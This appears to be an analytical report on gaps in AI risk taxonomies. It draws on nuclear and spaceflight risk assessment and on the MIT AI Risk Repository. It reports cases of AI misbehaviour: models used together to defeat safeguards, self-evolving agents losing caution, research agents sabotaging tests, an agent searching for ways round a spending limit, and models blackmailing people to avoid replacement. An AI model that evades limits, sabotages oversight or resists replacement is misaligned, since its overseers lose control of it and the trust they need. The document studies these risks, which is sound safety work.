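*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of the arrangement more cleanly. Groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. The researchers gave each agent a number, which was either the same for everyone in a group or different for each member. Both conditions used the same full set of numbers and prompts, so only the grouping differed. With two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, yet groups whose members had different numbers wasted less capacity, a difference that testing the agents one at a time could not have revealed.

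### General ability spread over many services

A system could also become generally capable without containing any generally capable agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) calls this prospect "comprehensive AI services". He expects AI to automate AI research and produce a growing range of services, each with a limited task such as translation or engineering design. One service would develop new services, so together they could eventually perform almost any task at a superintelligent level.

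Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar possibility, "patchwork AGI", in which agents reach general intelligence collectively by delegating to one another. For example, four agents might produce a financial report that none of them could write alone. One would find company filings, another would extract the figures, a third would analyse the trends, and a fourth would assign the work and assemble the results.

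In such a network, it may be unclear what level the system has reached. Every agent might count as narrow on Morris and colleagues' scale while the network as a whole counts as general. If a regulator required extra tests for any product at the level of Competent AGI, the requirement might never apply to any single product. Tomašev and colleagues note that patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival. They suggest watching for tasks that groups of agents routinely solve but no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

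Drexler argues that treating a set of services as one large agent is a mistake. A customer can ask one service for a plan and a competing service to criticise it, which is impossible if there is only one agent to ask. He says the leading risks would differ "in both nature and context" from those of a single AGI. However, most of the risks he lists would fit existing classes: services could help criminals, disrupt employment and privacy, or give people harmful, addictive products. The main exception is that services might interact so that together they behave like an agent nobody designed. Hammond and colleagues also discuss this possibility, but they know of no case among advanced AI agents that poses an obvious risk.

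Combining systems can already defeat safeguards. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues that paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that had few safeguards. Each model alone produced vulnerable code in under 3% of attempts, but an attacker who divided the work between them succeeded in 43%. This is misuse, so a taxonomy based on people's intentions covers it, but testers would miss it if they checked each model separately.

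Spreading capabilities across many agents may make some risks easier to manage. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulating the visible transactions between agents could be easier than aligning the opaque workings of a single AGI.

### Systems that keep learning after release

A language model's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers do this training before release, because teaching a model something new later can overwrite what it already knows. An agent can also change without new weights. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls an agent self-evolving if its own experience updates anything it will reuse, including its memories, tools and workflow rules.

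Whether such an agent has the fault depends on the date. The line between risks before and after deployment, which Yampolskiy already found blurry for self-improving AI, also becomes less informative.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself. One agent that had avoided phishing websites lost this caution completely after self-training. In *SEABench* (2026), an agent that had updated itself disclosed unnecessary access information, while an otherwise matching agent that had not updated itself did not. These failures differ from memory poisoning because they occur without an attacker.

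*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes how such a decline can happen. An agent breaks a rule, receives a high reward and does it again, and other agents may copy it. The paper calls this risk unique to self-evolving agents. The mechanism may be unique, but the resulting failures, such as visiting a phishing site or leaking access details, are familiar, and testers could catch many of them by repeating their usual tests after each update. A taxonomy based on outcomes already covers these failures, though one based on causes may need a new entry for gradual change during use.

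### Systems that other AI systems build

AI agents can write training code, generate training data and test new models, so the people who ordered the work may not know how it was done. This makes it even harder to determine what a system's creators intended or expected. A company can still be accountable for the result, so classes based on legal responsibility work better in these cases than classes based on the creators' beliefs.

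*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns of a "misalignment cycle", in which each misaligned research agent makes its more capable successor misaligned and sabotages the tests that would reveal this. The process could also start with an accidental error. According to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a flawed repair to a program could pass into the tools that developers use to build later systems, and possibly into the tests for those systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-run safety research could contain systematic errors that people fail to notice, leading them to trust a dangerous system even if no agent tried to deceive them. These are arguments about what could happen, and there is less evidence for them than there is about teams.

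Gaps in a taxonomy could do more damage here than elsewhere. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) points out that AI researchers have nothing to optimise against when a failure has no benchmark. If people write benchmarks from a taxonomy, a failure it omits may get no benchmark, and one generation of models could pass that failure on to the next.

### Whether an older class already covered these cases

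Defenders of existing taxonomies can reply that a class for harms with no single responsible party is older than most of these systems. *TASRA* included such a class, Type 1, in 2023, and Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe wrote about structural risk in 2019. On this view, new designs are mainly a problem for mid-level lists such as AILuminate's twelve hazards, and broader taxonomies can accommodate them.

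The reply is correct about coverage, but breadth makes the class less useful. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structural risk mainly as a way of looking at the incentives behind a harm, not as a fixed category. Its examples include a 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried that it would make the car look overcautious beside its competitors. The crash was partly due to their incentives and partly due to incompetence. If people can view any risk as structural, knowing that a risk is structural doesn't narrow down where to look.

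Suppose a hospital had read *TASRA* before asking nine agents to write its sepsis software. The discussion of Type 1 might usefully have prompted it to test the whole team. But the hospital commissioned the team itself, so a unified group was accountable and the case would not have been Type 1. The harm might not have been on a societal scale either. The remedies proposed for Type 1 are regulation and new norms for how agents behave. The hospital would not have learned from them that a group chat was unreliable or that it should appoint a safety lead. There was a more specific warning in psychology. Srinivasan and colleagues draw on a 1968 study by Darley and Latané of how responsibility diffuses among bystanders in an emergency.

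### When a risk needs a new class

A new design may only give an old risk a new mechanism. In that case testers need new tests, but the taxonomy doesn't need a new class. To tell the difference, an assessor can take three steps:

1. Compare the new design with an older one that uses the same model. If the harm is equally common in both, the design is not the cause, and the existing class can stay as it is.
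2. If the design does matter, find the existing class that fits best and run its tests on the whole system, repeating them whenever the system changes. If they miss the harm, write better ones.
3. Ask whether the usual remedy for that class would work. If it would, record a new mechanism under the old class. If the remedy has to act on something the class doesn't describe, create a new class.

The first step turns Hammond and colleagues' rule about single AI systems into an experiment. The third step matters because people use classes to decide what to do.

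| Case | Closest class and usual remedy | Would the remedy work? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker divides a harmful task between two models | Misuse: stop the attacker | Yes, if someone can connect the requests | New mechanism |
| An agent loses its caution about phishing sites | Mistakes: retrain it or restore an earlier version | Probably | New mechanism |
| A team writes software that misses sepsis cases | Misalignment: improve the model's training | Doubtful, since the same model did better alone | New class |
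| A flawed repair spreads to later systems | Mistakes: correct the faulty system | Not fully, since its successors keep the flaw | New class, if this happens in practice |

These classifications can change. If developers learned to train models that take responsibility for a whole team's work, the sepsis failure could count as misalignment again.

An assessor who applies the third step too strictly can also produce too many classes. Adding a team lead helped Claude agents share a computing budget, but letting only a lead check out barely helped with shared orders and bookings. With that change, 47% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded on a second try, compared with 46% without it. An assessor who required the same remedy for every case in a class would put these two failures in separate classes. Keeping them together is more practical because both remedies change how the agents work together rather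 than the model itself.

An assessor can take the second and third steps only after someone has noticed a harm. The comparison in the first step can come earlier, because a company can give the old and new designs the same tasks and look for differences in the results without knowing what might go wrong.

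## What nuclear and space engineers learned about missing failures

Nuclear and space engineers faced this problem decades before AI, with machines they understood far better. A list of the ways a reactor or rocket can fail may also have gaps, and both industries have operated long enough for us to see how much some of those gaps mattered.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of the danger from American nuclear power plants, under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. No plant had ever had a major release of radioactivity, so his team had to calculate the risk instead of counting accidents. The work took three years and became the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had just taken over as regulator.)

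The team combined fault trees with event trees, which run forwards in time. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether that system works. Each route through the tree is an accident sequence. The team used fault trees to calculate the probability that each safety system would fail, using data on pumps, valves and human errors. They then added up all the sequences that melted a reactor's core and got about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). With 100 reactors, the chance of a melt somewhere would be one in 200 each year.

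They also argued that their list contained everything important. They had identified every significant source of radioactivity at a plant. A large release was possible only if the fuel melted, and the physics of melting was well understood, so the team could work backwards from that event. They admitted that they could not prove they had considered every accident sequence, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

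They studied only the two types of water-cooled reactor in common use in the United States and left out gas-cooled and breeder reactors, which were still in development. They also refused to calculate the chance of a meltdown in 2000, when there might be 1,000 reactors, because those reactors would differ from the ones they had studied.

### What the Lewis review thought anyone could show

Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method but found that the study team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group also wrote that "it is conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when building event trees and fault trees.

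The reviewers' claim doesn't contradict the proof that a series of yes-or-no questions leaves nothing out, because they were talking about trees detailed enough to calculate with. A real plant has perhaps billions of routes from a first fault to a final outcome, so analysts have to pick out a few. The reviewers also pointed out that a valve sometimes leaks rather than being fully open or closed, which a two-way branch models badly.

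What matters, according to Lewis and colleagues, is whether analysts can show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to the risk. They counted an omission as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more. Let R be the risk from the listed sequences and M the risk from the missing ones. The list then passes if:

R + M < 2R, which means M < R

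This is a much weaker standard than logical completeness. A list could miss almost half of the total risk and still pass.

The reviewers could not agree on whether the *Reactor Safety Study* met even this standard. In the three years since its publication, nobody had found a new accident sequence that doubled or tripled the estimated risk. Operators had also seen no early signs of a major accident missing from the list, except possibly a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Some reviewers concluded that the missing sequences would multiply the risk by a small factor at most, rather than by ten. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether anyone could have such confidence about a system as complex as a nuclear plant.

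The operating record was too short to establish the true rate of core melts. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without one. The chance of such a record was 98.5% if the true rate was one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, and still 86% if the rate was ten times higher.

Gaps can also make a calculated risk too high. Rasmussen's team could not quantify how well operators improvise during an accident, as those at Browns Ferry did, so the trees left out many possible rescues. The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. In a policy statement of January 1979, the NRC accepted their findings and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, but still supported wider use of the method.

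### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, NRC historian Tom Wellock points out that Rasmussen's team had named small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both occurred in this accident. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation gave too little priority to either. The accident therefore belonged to classes already on the list, which the regulator had neglected.

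The list still omitted the possibility that the control room's instruments would be inadequate for diagnosing a problem. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, say that inadequate instruments were the main reason the accident led to a core melt. Rasmussen's team had not included this when they calculated the chance that the core would go without emergency cooling water. "Operator error" covers the accident, but an inspector who wanted to prevent it would have needed something closer to "operators cannot tell from their instruments what is wrong".

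The study's team had considered floods and earthquakes, so the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which followed an earthquake and a tsunami, was not a new kind of event either. Benjamin and colleagues class it as a known risk. They acknowledge that others would say engineers had underestimated it, but reply that a single accident cannot rule out bad luck. However, Lewis and colleagues had doubted the study's conclusion that earthquakes added almost nothing to the overall risk.

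Benjamin and colleagues compared the study's figure of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years with what happened worldwide.

| Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Multiple of the predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island and Chernobyl | the first 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Those two and Fukushima | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Fukushima only, as the one known risk | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |

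They conclude that the total risk in 1975 was four to ten times what the study predicted, and that the excess came from risks it had missed or underrated. The upper figure is doubtful, because a count that covers only the period in which two accidents happened tends to overstate the rate. Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a type the study did not cover, so it is not strictly a counterexample. Three accidents are also a small sample. Even if the predicted rate had been exactly right, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more in 15,000 reactor-years.

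### Completeness uncertainty

Nuclear regulators now have a name for this problem. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009), which the agency revised in 2017, deals with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the general name for the method that Rasmussen's team pioneered. It separates three kinds of uncertainty that come from a lack of knowledge:

- Parameter uncertainty is about a number, such as how often a pump fails.
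- Model uncertainty is about how to represent something, such as the way coolant leaks through a pump's seals.
- Completeness uncertainty is about what the analysis leaves out.

More data on pumps reduces parameter uncertainty, and analysts can try several leak models to see how much the choice matters. Neither step accounts for an accident missing from the analysis, so the total could still be wrong even if every number had a wide error bar.

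The NRC recommends a conservative or bounding analysis for known omissions. Suppose a plant's assessment leaves out fires, the listed risks come to 6 units, and the acceptable limit is 10. If engineers can show that fires would add no more than 3 units even on the worst assumptions, the plant passes without a detailed study of fires. This doesn't work for failures nobody has thought of, because engineers have nothing to make assumptions about.

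An earlier NRC draft listed two harder kinds of omission: phenomena that nobody has recognised, and recognised factors that people don't agree on how to model. The NRC explains in the guidance's summary that its answer includes monitoring plants, learning from what happens and correcting problems. This helps only if the first sign of a missing failure is a minor fault.

### Comparing calculated risk with the flight record

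NASA's *Understanding Risk* (2024) defines the total risk to an objective as the sum of the individual risks plus a term for "unknown and/or underappreciated" risk. This term is an "other" class with a numerical value, which NASA's engineers have tried to estimate from past flights.

The best-documented case is the Space Shuttle. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) took a risk model that included the lessons of 30 years of flights and applied it to earlier missions. It put the chance of losing the crew on the first flight at about one in 12. In 1982 a consulting firm had put it between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, although another analyst estimated one in 35 a year later, as Benjamin and colleagues report in a longer version of their paper.

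To remove what NASA had learned from the losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, they then set much lower probabilities for the two causes, solid rocket motor failure and damage from debris during launch. The difference between the two calculations is an estimate of the risk a careful analyst would have missed at the time. Just before the Challenger flight, the real risk was about five times what such an analyst would have calculated, and before the 87th flight it was about three times. These figures depend heavily on two accidents and on one author's judgement about what people would have believed without them.

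Before the Challenger accident, engineers knew that the rubber seals called O-rings could fail in the cold, and before the Columbia accident they knew that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues blame the accidents on poor validation and on overconfidence after earlier successes. Listing both failures in a taxonomy would have changed little unless it had also led someone to test how serious they were.

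Flying more didn't reduce the risk by itself. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The big improvements came only after events such as the two accidents. The total risk also went up by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, in response to a directive from the workplace safety regulator, and more debris hit the orbiter.

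Uncrewed rockets provide more data. Across 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1999, about 28% of the first few launches failed to reach orbit, compared with 7% over the long run. The total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each cause of failure after it appeared. Rockets differed widely in how far their initial risk exceeded the risk from known causes. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, whose development was very rushed, the initial risk was about ten times the risk from known causes. For the American Delta, the two were almost equal, because its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

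From these cases, Benjamin and colleagues suggest how much to add to a calculated risk before a system first operates. Their conditions, slightly simplified, are these:

| Type of system | Missing risk, as a multiple of known risk |
|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk now steady | 0 |
| New, but with little time pressure, safety first and no major new technology | about 1 |
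| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety first and an inclusive management | about 2 |
| The same, but with cost or schedule at least as important as safety and a hierarchical management | about 4 |
| Extreme time pressure, with designs well beyond what the organisation understands | up to 9 |

The Lewis group's standard requires M to be smaller than R, and only the first row clearly meets it. Most of the evidence comes from spaceflight. Nobody had calculated the known risk in advance for most of the rockets, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer it from the failure record.

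Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, offer a more formal method. They add a branch for "unknown causes" to the fault tree at every level where people have some overall belief about reliability. Let K be the probability of failure from known causes, U the probability from unknown causes and T the total. If the known and unknown causes are independent, the system survives only if it escapes both:

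1 − T = (1 − K)(1 − U), so U = (T − K) / (1 − K)

If the fault tree gives K = 10% and experts believe T = 30%, then U is about 22%. Everett and Dezfuli also handle cases where K and T are known only as ranges, and where the fault tree's result changes what the experts believe about T.

The method needs a believable value for T that does not come from the list of causes, and rocket engineers can get one from past launches. Everett and Dezfuli note that even mature launch vehicles have failed about once in 200 launches, so a new design is unlikely to do better than one in 500. If an analyst adds up the known causes for a new rocket and gets one in 5,000, at least 90% of the risk is probably missing from the analysis. The calculation doesn't identify the missing causes, but it gives managers a reason not to trust the one in 5,000 figure.

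### Hazard analysis for AI

Some AI researchers have borrowed these methods. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes an "aspect-oriented" hazard analysis, in which assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's aspects, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. They then trace how each could lead to harm. The aim is systematic coverage, a more modest goal than proving that nothing is missing.

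Identifying AI risks from the system instead of from past incidents is much like starting from the sources of radioactivity in a plant. Rasmussen's team could find every significant source because they knew where the fuel was, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after its release, when users try something new.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) addresses accidents in which every part works as its designers intended. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one organisation's software used metric units while another supplied data in imperial units. A search for broken components would not have found this mismatch. Leveson claims in the *STPA Handbook* that the method can find, early in development, "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously discovered only once a system was in use.

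Analysts using STPA draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system. For each command in the diagram, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For the team of agents that wrote software for treating sepsis, one command is the manager's instruction to run the finished program on real patient records. Before the team wrote any code, an analyst could have asked what would happen if nobody gave this instruction, and so identified the failure that Srinivasan and colleagues found.

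The four questions cover almost every way a command can go wrong, but only for commands in the diagram, and the people who draw it may leave something out. If two shop-keeping agents start to agree prices by email, for example, they create a link that isn't in the diagram. STPA therefore works well for finding overlooked interactions in a system whose connections are known, but less well for agents that can make new connections themselves.

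### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

Reactor engineers could argue that the accidents they had left out added little to the total risk. Every large release of radioactivity from a reactor requires the fuel to melt, so even an unlisted accident has to get past the same cooling systems and containment building. The argument is harder to make for AI, partly because a general-purpose agent can do harm through fraud, bad medical advice or an attack on a power grid, which share no step where a safeguard could stop them all.

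Calling something "small" also requires a total to compare it with. For reactors the total is the rate of core melts, and for rockets it is the share of launches that fail. A company that releases a new AI model has no equivalent of "about one in 200" for the chance that the model causes a catastrophe. People give estimates, but these come from arguments rather than the record of a hundred similar systems, so putting one into Everett and Dezfuli's formula would make U look more precise than it is.

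The flight record helped because engineers kept launching much the same rocket and fixing what broke. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new model may lose old faults and gain new ones. However, Benjamin and colleagues note that full tests of a spacecraft in realistic conditions cost too much to repeat often, whereas a company can run a model through a million trials before releasing it. AI developers can therefore build up a record of common failures faster than any rocket programme did. The trials are much less informative about rare failures, or about a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

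The most important difference between a reactor and an AI agent is that a reactor doesn't search for failures that the analysts missed. Rasmussen's team could therefore treat an accident that required an unlikely sequence of faults as improbable. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to get round an agent's spending limit, and its developers have found and blocked 990. If the agent tried one at random, it would hit an open one 1% of the time, and the developers could fairly say that they had left out only a small part of the risk. But if the agent has a reason to get round the limit and keeps searching, it will probably find one of the ten, so the share of routes missing from the list is a poor measure of the risk.

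## How complete published AI risk taxonomies have proved

Rocket engineers could check their lists of failures against hundreds of launches. The nearest equivalent for AI is the MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues' database of published risks. They fixed its categories in 2024 and have added new frameworks since, so the additions show how well those categories cover material they had not seen.

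### Three rounds of fitting

Slattery and colleagues sorted risks by the harm they do. They started from a list of 20 language-model risks in six areas, which Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022, and revised it in three rounds.

The first round used 100 entries. Most of those that didn't fit concerned AI systems that fail or behave unsafely, weak security, and competition or poor governance, so the team added a seventh area for safety and failures. The second round used another 100 entries, and the team reworded classes that made sense only for systems that write text. After the third round, which used the remaining 577 entries, they split one class in two because it mixed up what a misaligned system does with what a system can do. This left 23 classes, which they call subdomains, in seven areas. They then considered the taxonomy complete for the risks in the database.

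The area missing from Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 list now holds 26% of all entries, more than any other area. Their list covered only language models, but a company that had adopted it for AI in general would have had no obvious place for about a quarter of the risks other authors raised. After the first round, every change was made within an existing area, so the broad areas seem to settle early, leaving gaps only in the finer categories within them.

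One author sorted the entries in all three rounds and discussed the results with colleagues, so whether an entry "fits" depended largely on one person's judgement. A coder who tries hard enough can also fit almost any entry under a heading as broad as "lack of capability or robustness".

The repository's second taxonomy, which sorts risks by cause, relies more openly on residual classes. It records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Each question allows the answer "other", which applies to 20% of entries for who or what caused the risk, 30% for intent and 25% for timing. After the first round, the coders wanted to separate vague entries from those with an unusual cause, such as aliens, which one source mentions. The final version puts both in "other", along with harms that arise between people and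 AI. Anyone looking there for a new kind of cause therefore has to sort through many vaguely worded entries.

### One new class in 31 frameworks

The repository has had four versions, whose dates and approximate sizes appear in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

| Version | Frameworks | Entries | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| December 2024 | 56 | about 1,070 | 23 |
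| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

The 24th class is multi-agent risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) still described a major revision as a stretch goal for 2025. According to *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the new class came with the 65-framework version and reflected recent research on complex interactions between agents. That dates it to April 2025, two months after Hammond and colleagues published their paper on multi-agent risks, which is one of the frameworks in the database.

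The 31 further frameworks, with 948 entries, required only one new class. This is better evidence than the original fit, because the 23 classes existed before the new entries were added. It is still a fairly easy test, because people who write frameworks read one another's work, and later frameworks partly repeat earlier ones. Slattery and colleagues also excluded documents that were not in English or that covered only one category of risk, one industry or one tool. A paper reporting a single new failure would therefore not qualify, and the failure would enter the database only after someone included it in a general list.

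The new class may also have been overdue. *TASRA* was in the database from the start, and its main warning was about harm from many systems interacting. The coders filed its contents under weapons and mass harm, competitive dynamics, governance failure and lack of robustness, where they remain. All five frameworks that now count as covering multi-agent risks appeared in 2024 or 2025. In 2023 the taxonomy had a class for every risk in the record, but nobody looking through its 23 headings would have seen this one.

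The search for frameworks had a similar problem. The team used machine learning to decide which of thousands of papers to read first, and to check the search, they had picked four key papers in advance that it should find. The first model ranked one of the four several thousand places down, but a second model surfaced it within two records. Makers of taxonomies could run a similar check by holding back a few known risks and seeing whether people given only the class names think of them.

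### What a single framework covers

The median framework in the 2026 version covers 8 of the 24 classes, and the range runs from 1 to 20. None covers all 24. The broadest, a 2024 catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues, omits unequal performance across groups, the loss of a shared sense of reality, the devaluation of human effort, and AI welfare. Here is how it compares with some frameworks from earlier sections:

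| Framework | Classes covered, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Gipiškis and colleagues | 20 |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | 13 |
| AILuminate | 6 |
| *TASRA* | 4 |
| Yampolskiy's pathways | 4 |
| Hammond and colleagues | 1 |

The count measures which kinds of risk a document describes, not which kinds its classes could hold, so a low count doesn't show that a taxonomy is incomplete. *TASRA* gets 4 even though it has a class for every societal-scale harm by construction. Hammond and colleagues set out to cover only one kind of risk. The count is more useful to someone choosing a checklist, because a company that worked from the median framework would not be prompted to consider 16 kinds of risk that other authors had already described.

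How complete a framework appears also depends on how finely one divides the risks. The average framework covers 67% of Slattery and colleagues' seven areas but only about a third of their 24 classes.

### Experts who had to use the classes

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the 24 classes in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study had 272 experts from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the classes they knew about, so each class had between 34 and 163 raters. For each class, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They judged that, if organisations carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 classes each had at least a 10% chance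 of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study aimed to rank the risks, but it also shows what happens when people other than a taxonomy's makers have to apply it. Saeri and colleagues write that they chose Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy partly because its designers meant it to be both mutually exclusive and exhaustive. Slattery and colleagues, several of whom also ran the Delphi study, say that the taxonomy's areas are not mutually exclusive.

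Saeri and colleagues concede that two classes overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities", which came out of the split in the third round, covers what a system can do, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs in both. The experts gave the two classes the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, and almost the same chance of catastrophe, 21.0% and 21.5%. They may have been rating much the same scenarios twice. Because of this overlap, a government that funded both classes in proportion to their ratings might pay twice to address the same danger.

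Some of the written comments suggest that experts also had trouble finding the right class. One expert listed deaths from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine under dangerous capabilities, although the study's rule would put them under weapons. Another asked for a new category for people refused loans because of a biased system, although the survey's "affected stakeholder" category already covered them. Two others doubted that their class was a separate risk. One thought that a lack of transparency mattered only through the harms it leads to, and the other described multi-agent systems as a catalyst for other risks.

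These are individual remarks that the researchers selected, so they don't show how often experts disagreed about where a risk belongs, but they do show that a class can exist without its users noticing it. It would be easy to measure how often that happens by having several people sort the same unfamiliar cases independently.

Saeri and colleagues write that the 24 categories in their survey may omit or obscure some outcomes, and that each category groups different threats, such as a state's autonomous weapons programme and one person misusing an off-the-shelf tool. They accepted this because finer categories would have made the survey too long. Slattery and colleagues are more concerned about risks that fall between categories, and expect new ones to emerge where the areas in their taxonomy meet.

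### AI welfare

AI welfare, the risk of people mistreating AI systems that can have experiences, was the class that caused the most trouble. The taxonomy had included it since 2024, although only one of the original 43 frameworks mentioned it and only two of the current 74 do.

The experts had a class for the risk but no severity scale that fit it. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, but none in which an AI system could be the victim. Experts had instructions to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it for AI systems, which they found difficult. The questions on vulnerability also left out AI systems, because all the actors and sectors were human roles or institutions. When assessing responsibility, experts disagreed about whether the harm in question was to AI systems or to people.

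The comments describe at least two risks. One expert thought it more than 99.999% likely that nothing would come of the issue, but added that if AI systems could suffer, people might very quickly cause far more suffering than factory farming ever has. Another thought current systems were very probably incapable of having welfare and was more worried about people making harmful decisions because they believed otherwise. The first risk comes from wrongly denying AI systems moral status and the second from wrongly granting it, so a precaution against one could easily make the other worse.

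Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main figures and warn readers not to take its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. They add that, for the same reason, the study probably undercounts harm to animals.

A taxonomy can therefore have a class for every risk while the scales, questions and budgets used with it are still designed around a particular kind of victim. The domain D has to specify both who can be harmed and which systems can cause the harm. If D covers only harm to people, the first expert's worry is outside it and can't be a counterexample. Extending D to any being that can suffer means that the class belongs in the list and that the severity scale needs an eleventh column, which nobody yet knows how to fill in.

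### A backtest on three older lists

Another way to test an older taxonomy is to take events its authors had not seen and ask, for each one, whether the taxonomy had a class for it and whether that class would have prompted anyone to look for it.

Three lists from 2022 and 2023 make a reasonable sample because they sort risks differently. Weidinger and colleagues (2022) sort mainly by harm, and *TASRA* sorts by accountability. Shevlane and colleagues (2023) list dangerous capabilities, including deception, manipulation, cyber-offence and situational awareness (a system's knowledge of what it is and whether anyone is testing it).

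Three later findings can serve as the events:

- Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow training can spoil a model's behaviour in general. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that it didn't mention to the user. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security, the effect disappeared.
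- Since 2025, lawsuits and news reports have alleged that chatbots encouraged users' delusions, often over weeks of conversation.
- Anthropic reported in 2025 that models in simulated workplaces would sometimes blackmail people to avoid being replaced. One of the experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues cited these experiments as a reason for concern.

| Event | Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | *TASRA*, 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 |
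|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training spoils general behaviour | Classes for some of the answers, none for the cause | A class only if a whole society suffers | No listed capability fits |
| Chatbots encourage delusions | Overreliance and unsafe use | Type 2, 3 or 4, if widespread | Manipulation, loosely |
| Models resort to blackmail | No clear class | A class only if a whole society suffers | Manipulation and situational awareness |

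The blackmail result is the clearest success. Shevlane and colleagues listed capabilities for developers to test for, and someone testing for "manipulation" could well have built a simulated office to see what a model would do there. The idea that a system might resist replacement was also much older, as Omohundro's example of a chess robot shows.

The clearest miss in the three lists is emergent misalignment, as Betley and colleagues call their finding. The hostile answers fit existing classes such as offensive language, so a list based on outcomes covers them once they occur. But none of the lists would have led a company to check how a model answers questions about philosophy after fine-tuning it on bad code. Shevlane and colleagues came closest, since they also proposed testing whether models are inclined to use their capabilities for harm. A developer who repeated those tests after every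 round of training, however minor, would probably have found the problem without predicting it.

Weidinger and colleagues partly anticipated the delusions. Their taxonomy had a class for people who treat a system as human and come to rely on it unsafely, which they marked as anticipated but not yet observed. A tester using that class would have checked what a chatbot says to someone in a crisis, but would have been less likely to test whether it would spend a month agreeing with a user who starts with a mildly odd belief. "Manipulation" is also a slightly misleading label, because it suggests that the system pushes its own message, when the allegation is that the system went along with the user's.

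The delusion cases combine two risks that were in the literature by 2024, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and users' emotional dependence on it. Slattery and colleagues file the first under misinformation and the second under human-computer interaction, and they expect new risks to appear in such gaps between areas. One Delphi expert put "LLM psychosis", an informal name for the problem, under false information. Others might well have chosen "overreliance and unsafe use", which ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth in their severity ratings.

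The most useful warning was the story of the email assistant in *TASRA*, rather than any class of risk. A developer who read the story might have asked what months of training on users' approval would do to a vulnerable person, but one who read only the label "Type 3: worse than expected" would not have thought to ask.

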